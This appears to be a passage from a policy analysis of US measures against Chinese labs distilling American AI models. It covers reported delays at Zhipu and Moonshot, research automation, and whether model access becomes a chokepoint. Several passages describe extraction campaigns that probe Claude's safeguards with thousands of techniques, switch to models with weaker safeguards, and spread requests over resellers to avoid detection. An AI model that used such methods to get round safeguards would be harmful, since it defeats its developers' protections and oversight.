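China has rejected the accusations throughout. Its embassy called the claims in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Ministry of Commerce replied to the September advisory by calling distillation neutral and common and threatening countermeasures. It also accused Washington of "a clear double standard" and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to Chen and Li's (2026) Global Times article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

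The ministry's defence of distillation in general doesn't address the agencies' complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use. The Global Times has a stronger objection, that the advisory provided no evidence. The agencies made specific claims, but an outsider could verify hardly any of them.

The ministry didn't say what the countermeasures would be. The Global Times mentions that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. Beijing could therefore hurt some American companies by telling its labs to stop publishing new models, though it would also give up much of the foreign influence those models have gained.

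Chinese officials were more flexible in private. According to Reuters' sources, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments, but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft. That offer may achieve little, because the two governments would first have to agree on when training on a model's answers amounts to theft.

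### The delays of November

If the clampdown worked, it should eventually delay the labs that relied most on American models. The first reports of such delays came in late November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* said that the US government and American AI companies were aggressively attacking methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November, gives details from anonymous people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot.

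The effects are hard to attribute because two things changed at nearly the same time. American companies had been strengthening their defences since the summer. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Renting such chips had been a way around the ban on importing them.

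| Reported effect | Cause that the sources give | Status on 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5 misses its planned November release | Partly better safeguards against distillation | Behind schedule |
| GLM-5.5 slips into early 2027 or later | The computing rule | Forecast |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases grows from six months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing power | Forecast, if that loss occurs |

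Only the first row is evidence about distillation, and it comes from one person, who said the safeguards were part of the reason for the delay. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, a delay of at most two months. The computing rule can't explain much of this delay, because a model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, although some data centres may have turned Chinese customers away earlier.

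The delay could have other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's previous releases, and training runs at a new scale often go wrong. A Zhipu employee might also prefer to blame American safeguards for an engineering problem. One late model is weak evidence for Reuters' conclusion that the efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic "have slowed Chinese AI development".

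Zhipu is also still releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters thanks to a new design. If that is even roughly true, the delay to GLM-5.5 sets Zhipu back less than it seems to.

Still, the source's explanation is plausible. Anthropic says Zhipu collected Claude's reasoning in June and had Claude clean it, and a lab that had planned its post-training around such data would need a replacement. Zhipu could generate the data with its own model, but that would take more computing power, and the work would run on Zhipu's chips instead of another company's. Suppose it wants a million correct solutions to hard problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt. A teacher model that succeeds on 60% of attempts would need to write about 8 billion tokens, while Zhipu's own model would need to write 50 billion if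 it succeeds on 10%.

Losing a teacher model therefore increases a lab's need for chips, while the new rule reduces the supply. Together, the two measures could cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate effects, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the delay between them.

Moonshot's estimate covers only computing power. It assumes that overseas access ends completely, but the rule requires licences, and the Commerce Department might grant some. It is also too early to see any delay. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so on Moonshot's usual schedule the next major release is due in mid-January. If the interval doubled, that release would come in July 2027 or later. The computing rule already appears to be having some effect. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting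 an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in a few weeks, from $7.72 to $7.19.

Comparing ByteDance with Zhipu and Moonshot could help separate the causes. If ByteDance refuses to train on the outputs of rivals' models, better safeguards against distillation shouldn't slow it down, but a shortage of overseas chips could. If Zhipu and Moonshot fall behind schedule in early 2027 while ByteDance stays on schedule, the safeguards would look more important. If all three fall behind, the computing rule is the more likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because ByteDance can afford to pay more for the remaining computing power.

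## Whether automated research turns model access into a chokepoint

Better safeguards against distillation may have delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5 by a month or two, a minor setback. Such safeguards would matter more to a lab where AI did most of the research, because the best model it could use would limit how fast it worked. If American companies own that model and can withhold it from a rival, they control a chokepoint, an input the rival needs and can't readily get elsewhere.

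### Four tests

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments come to control chokepoints. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can shut others out. One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. Banks use it because other banks do, so the United States and its allies can do great harm to a country by cutting off its banks.

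Oil is different because it has too many sellers for any one government to control supply from a single point. The internet does have hubs, many of them American, but Washington lacked the legal means to make companies cut other countries off. It could still use the hubs to gather information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

Their account suggests four tests for access to AI models:

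- Do a few suppliers within one government's reach control the best models?
- Would a rival struggle to replace those models?
- Can the suppliers keep the rival out?
- Can the suppliers and their government bear the cost?

A model is easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank that builds its own messaging system has no one to exchange messages with, but a programmer can switch from Claude to Kimi even if everyone else stays with Claude. Model access therefore has to pass the second test on quality alone.

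The best models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. But no one company can cut off access alone. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to extract cyber-security skills from Fable, Anthropic's best model, and gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

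### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors.

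IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator rated the tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "Leading" level, one step below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did no category of work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

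The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how much more of the work Claude does. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task if it does more than half of it. If its contribution to a typical task rose from 45% to 55%, the share of tasks it led could go from almost none to almost all. Claude also rated its own role, and a rating for each category of task doesn't show how much time Claude saved.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Engineers can let Claude write most of their code and still spend their time deciding what to build and waiting for results.

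Claude is also getting better at some of those decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Because the test concentrated on difficult points, where people are more likely to choose badly, it doesn't show that Claude would do better over a whole project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench test in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. Reproducing other people's experiments is useful but much easier than devising good ones.

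Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that concern is justified, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowing how to organise research around its models, which a rival can't buy from a reseller.

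### Automation at the Chinese labs

The Chinese evidence comes mostly from individual projects, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%. The table gives examples from *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October survey by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where an agent can work safely.

| Lab | What it says it automated | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
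| Zhipu | Building the system that runs GLM-5.3-Flash for customers, on 100,000 Chinese chips | Finished in two weeks, with 3.2 times the throughput of the starting version |
| ModelBest | Writing ForgeTrain, a program for pre-training models | Matched Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 8 hours and beat it in two and a half days |
| DeepSeek | Creating sandboxes for training agents | About 3 million a day |
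| Moonshot | Watching training runs and repairing faults | An agent picks one of 26 recovery plans and restores the run |

Zhipu's result is the most relevant, because its own GLM-5.3 did the work. The company says the finished system matched mainstream Nvidia chips on utilisation and cost per token. The 3.2-fold gain is less impressive than it looks, since the first version of such a system is usually slow. DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes also show little about AI, because ordinary software can copy an environment millions of times.

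ModelBest, a smaller Beijing company, says ForgeTrain would have taken three to five top engineers more than six months to write. Even if that is right, the job suited AI unusually well, since the agent could measure its program's speed after every change and had Megatron-LM as a target. 雷峰网 doesn't name the model that wrote ForgeTrain. If it was Claude or GPT, the project would show that ModelBest depends on American models, not that it can replace them.

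The survey also cites *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September paper by 35 researchers from ByteDance, SenseTime, several universities and other institutions. They divide self-improving AI into five levels and place most leading labs worldwide between the first and second. Inventing better methods still seems harder than engineering. 新智元 (2026), in *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？*, reports that the strongest models did not show much promise at inventing them on MLS-Bench, a set of 140 research tasks in 12 fields.

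The Chinese labs have therefore automated some of the jobs for which Anthropic says their competitors used Claude. For example, Moonshot's agent looks after training runs, as SenseTime allegedly used Claude to do. Neither the survey nor Anthropic's report shows how much slower a lab is when it uses a Chinese model for this work.

### How a better model's advantage grows

A simple formula shows why that difference could become important. Suppose people would need one year to finish a research project. AI takes over a share $p$ of the work, measured by the time people would have spent on it, and does that share $k$ times as fast. The project now takes $(1-p)+p/k$ years, so the overall speed-up is

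$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}.$$

The table compares a lab whose model works ten times as fast as people with a lab whose model works four times as fast.

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up with the better model | Speed-up with the weaker model | Advantage of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 3.1 | 71% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 3.9 | 136% |

When AI does half the work, a better model can't help much, because people still take six months to do their half of a year's ordinary research. In one calendar year, the lab with the better model would do only about 0.2 years more of ordinary research than the other lab. When AI does 90% of the work, the difference is 2.2 years.

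Current speeds suggest the advantage is still small. If Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, and Claude is ten times as fast as people on the work it takes over, then $p$ is below about 56%. At that share, a lab with the better model would be at most 17% faster than one with the weaker model.

The formula understates the advantage in one respect, because a better model can also take over more kinds of work. If the weaker model could do only 70% of the research while the better one did 90%, the speed-ups would be 2.1 and 5.3. The formula also leaves out compounding, since a lab that works faster gets its next model sooner, and that model may speed up its work further. But the slower lab can learn from the faster one's papers and products, which would help it catch up.

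### Computing power for experiments

The most important omission is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a better coding agent doesn't make the chips run faster.

Suppose a lab without AI spends 40% of a project's time waiting for experiments and 60% on other work. Now suppose AI does 90% of that other work, at the same two speeds as before. The speed-ups below are relative to a fully equipped lab without AI.

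| Chips available | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Half | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With all its chips, the lab gains only about 16% from the better model, down from 71% in the simple formula. With half its chips, every experiment takes twice as long and the lab loses most of the benefit of AI. It would be much better off with the weaker model and all its chips than with the better model and half of them. This is a harsh case, since researchers can do other work while an experiment runs, but it shows why a government might slow a rival more by restricting chips than by restricting access to models.

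Researchers disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about a 40-fold gain if the observed one was fourfold. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that estimate.

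If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, the better model's 71% advantage in labour becomes a 26% advantage in progress on Redwood Research's guess, and 11% on Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic has argued strongly for keeping its models from Chinese labs, but its own estimate implies a smaller benefit from doing so than Redwood's guess does, at least through faster research.

Some Chinese developers also regard chips as the more serious shortage. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). He said his team responded by redesigning the whole system, making it 55 times as efficient in two months. Even if the gain for research was a small fraction of that, a chip shortage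 doesn't set a fixed limit on what a lab can do.

A better model can make up for missing chips if it chooses better experiments. In the example above, a lab that has half the chips but needs half as many experiments gets back to a speed-up of 1.9. Claude's improvement at choosing next steps is therefore more relevant to whether access becomes a chokepoint than the amount of code it writes. A Chinese model can probably write the code for an experiment nearly as well as Claude, but if Claude were much better at choosing which experiments to run, a lab that lost access to it would need more computing power as well as more time.

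### Models that nobody can buy

The case for a chokepoint is strongest for models that American labs don't sell to the public. Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 off general sale, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil them. It could have missed some, but a distiller would first need access through an approved customer. Hiding a Chinese lab among a small group of approved users would be much harder than hiding it among the thousands of programmers who use Opus, as a reseller can.

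The size of the advantage is uncertain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on an online forum, gives reasons for caution about the jump to Mythos Preview. The jump may partly reflect a larger model, in which case progress could slow again once models stop growing so fast. Anthropic may also have optimised more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. If model size explains most of the jump, a rival with enough chips could make a similar one, and the chokepoint would be chips rather than model access.

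Yan's view of the gap between Chinese and American AI gives some support to the case for withholding models. 钛媒体's *MiniMax怎样实现AGI ？* reports a podcast interview in which he put what remains of the gap at 5%, but said that closing it might be much harder than closing the first 95%. He wasn't recommending that American labs deny anyone access, but if he is right, Chinese labs' success with models a little below the frontier doesn't show that they can soon replace the best ones.

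Chinese open-weight models trail US frontier models by months (about six for GLM-5.2, by the US government's assessment), and each month now brings more progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. If a lab stays six months behind through such an acceleration, its gap in capability almost doubles.

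Withholding a model doesn't completely stop other labs from acquiring its capabilities. If Anthropic withheld Mythos but trained a public model on its answers, a lab that distilled the public model could gain some of Mythos's skill. Anthropic could avoid this by not training public models on Mythos's answers, but its paying customers would then get worse models.

### Hiding an automated research department

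Distillation needs many exchanges, but it can end once a lab has its data. A lab that used Claude to do its research would need access every day. If it had a hundred researchers, and each one's agents sent 500 requests a day, the total would be 50,000, about 3% of the daily average that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The lab could spread these requests over a few resellers and make them look like the work of ordinary programmers.

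Automating most of a large lab's research would be much harder to hide. Ten thousand agents each sending 60 requests an hour around the clock would make 14.4 million requests a day, nearly five times Alibaba's alleged peak. A supplier would probably notice that total even if it missed the individual accounts. The lab would also have to show a competitor its code, failed experiments and plans, so even with permission, a sensible lab would hesitate to run its whole research programme this way.

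As automation grows, a Chinese lab therefore has more reason to use its own model for research and distill American models to improve it. Denying access would have to prevent every successful distillation campaign, because the lab's model keeps what it learns from even one. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the lab used the few techniques that worked to launch a larger campaign.

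Chips are easier to control than models on general sale. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide, whereas resellers can replace banned accounts within hours. Chip controls leak too, as rentals of advanced chips abroad showed. A smuggled chip keeps working for years, while Anthropic can switch off a model for everyone, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A model withheld from general sale is probably easier to protect than either, because it stays on its owner's servers and the owner can approve each user, though somebody could still steal its parameters.

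### Substitutes and costs

Farrell and Newman warn that countries respond to chokepoints by building alternatives. The American decision in 2018 to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains seems to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. Zhipu's cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips shows how far this substitution can go. A lab can replace a model faster than a country can replace its chip suppliers, because training a model takes months and doesn't require building a factory.

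Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, argues that a fairly ordinary model can keep improving a system if it has something to improve, a reliable way to check the result and steady feedback. 雷峰网 quotes him as saying that what drives the research loop "is not intelligence, but the closed loop itself". He sells a competing model, so he has an interest in this view, but it fits the evidence from engineering, where Zhipu's agent could measure whether its changes made the system faster. His argument is weaker for research ideas that can only be tested with a long training run, since a model that guesses badly there wastes a lot of computing power.

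Zhipu plans to make GLM-6.0 a "fully self-trained" model, and to put about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising into self-improving systems. Tang confirmed the goal on 31 August, almost a year after Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies. The restrictions may have made the plan more urgent, but Zhipu would have had reason to try it anyway. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) had already reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI.

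Denying access to models also deprives the United States of information. When foreign researchers use Claude, Anthropic can sometimes see what they are working on, which is the panopticon effect on a small scale. Anthropic describes a researcher who wrote quarterly progress reports on a state research programme with Claude's help, and says that such users inadvertently disclose information with defensive value. It closed the accounts involved in May, and presumably lost that source of information about the programme.

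The more serious harm could be the loss of allies' trust. Farrell and Newman think American control over networks would erode fastest if allies decided Washington was abusing it. After Washington's export order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a German company that had built its product on the model would have had good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, because nobody can switch off such a model remotely. Losing Chinese customers would hurt American labs less than making European customers doubt they will keep their access.

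Access to models on general sale is not yet a chokepoint for a lab as strong as Zhipu or Moonshot, which can replace them for most research jobs and can easily reach them through resellers. Withheld models come closer to being a chokepoint, and could become one if they get much better at choosing experiments and no open-weight model catches up within a few months. The Chinese labs' lag should then lengthen as American research speeds up, even after allowing for the shortage of chips. If the lag stayed near six months while American labs worked several times as fast, that would suggest that the Chinese labs had found adequate substitutes or were still learning from the American models they could reach.
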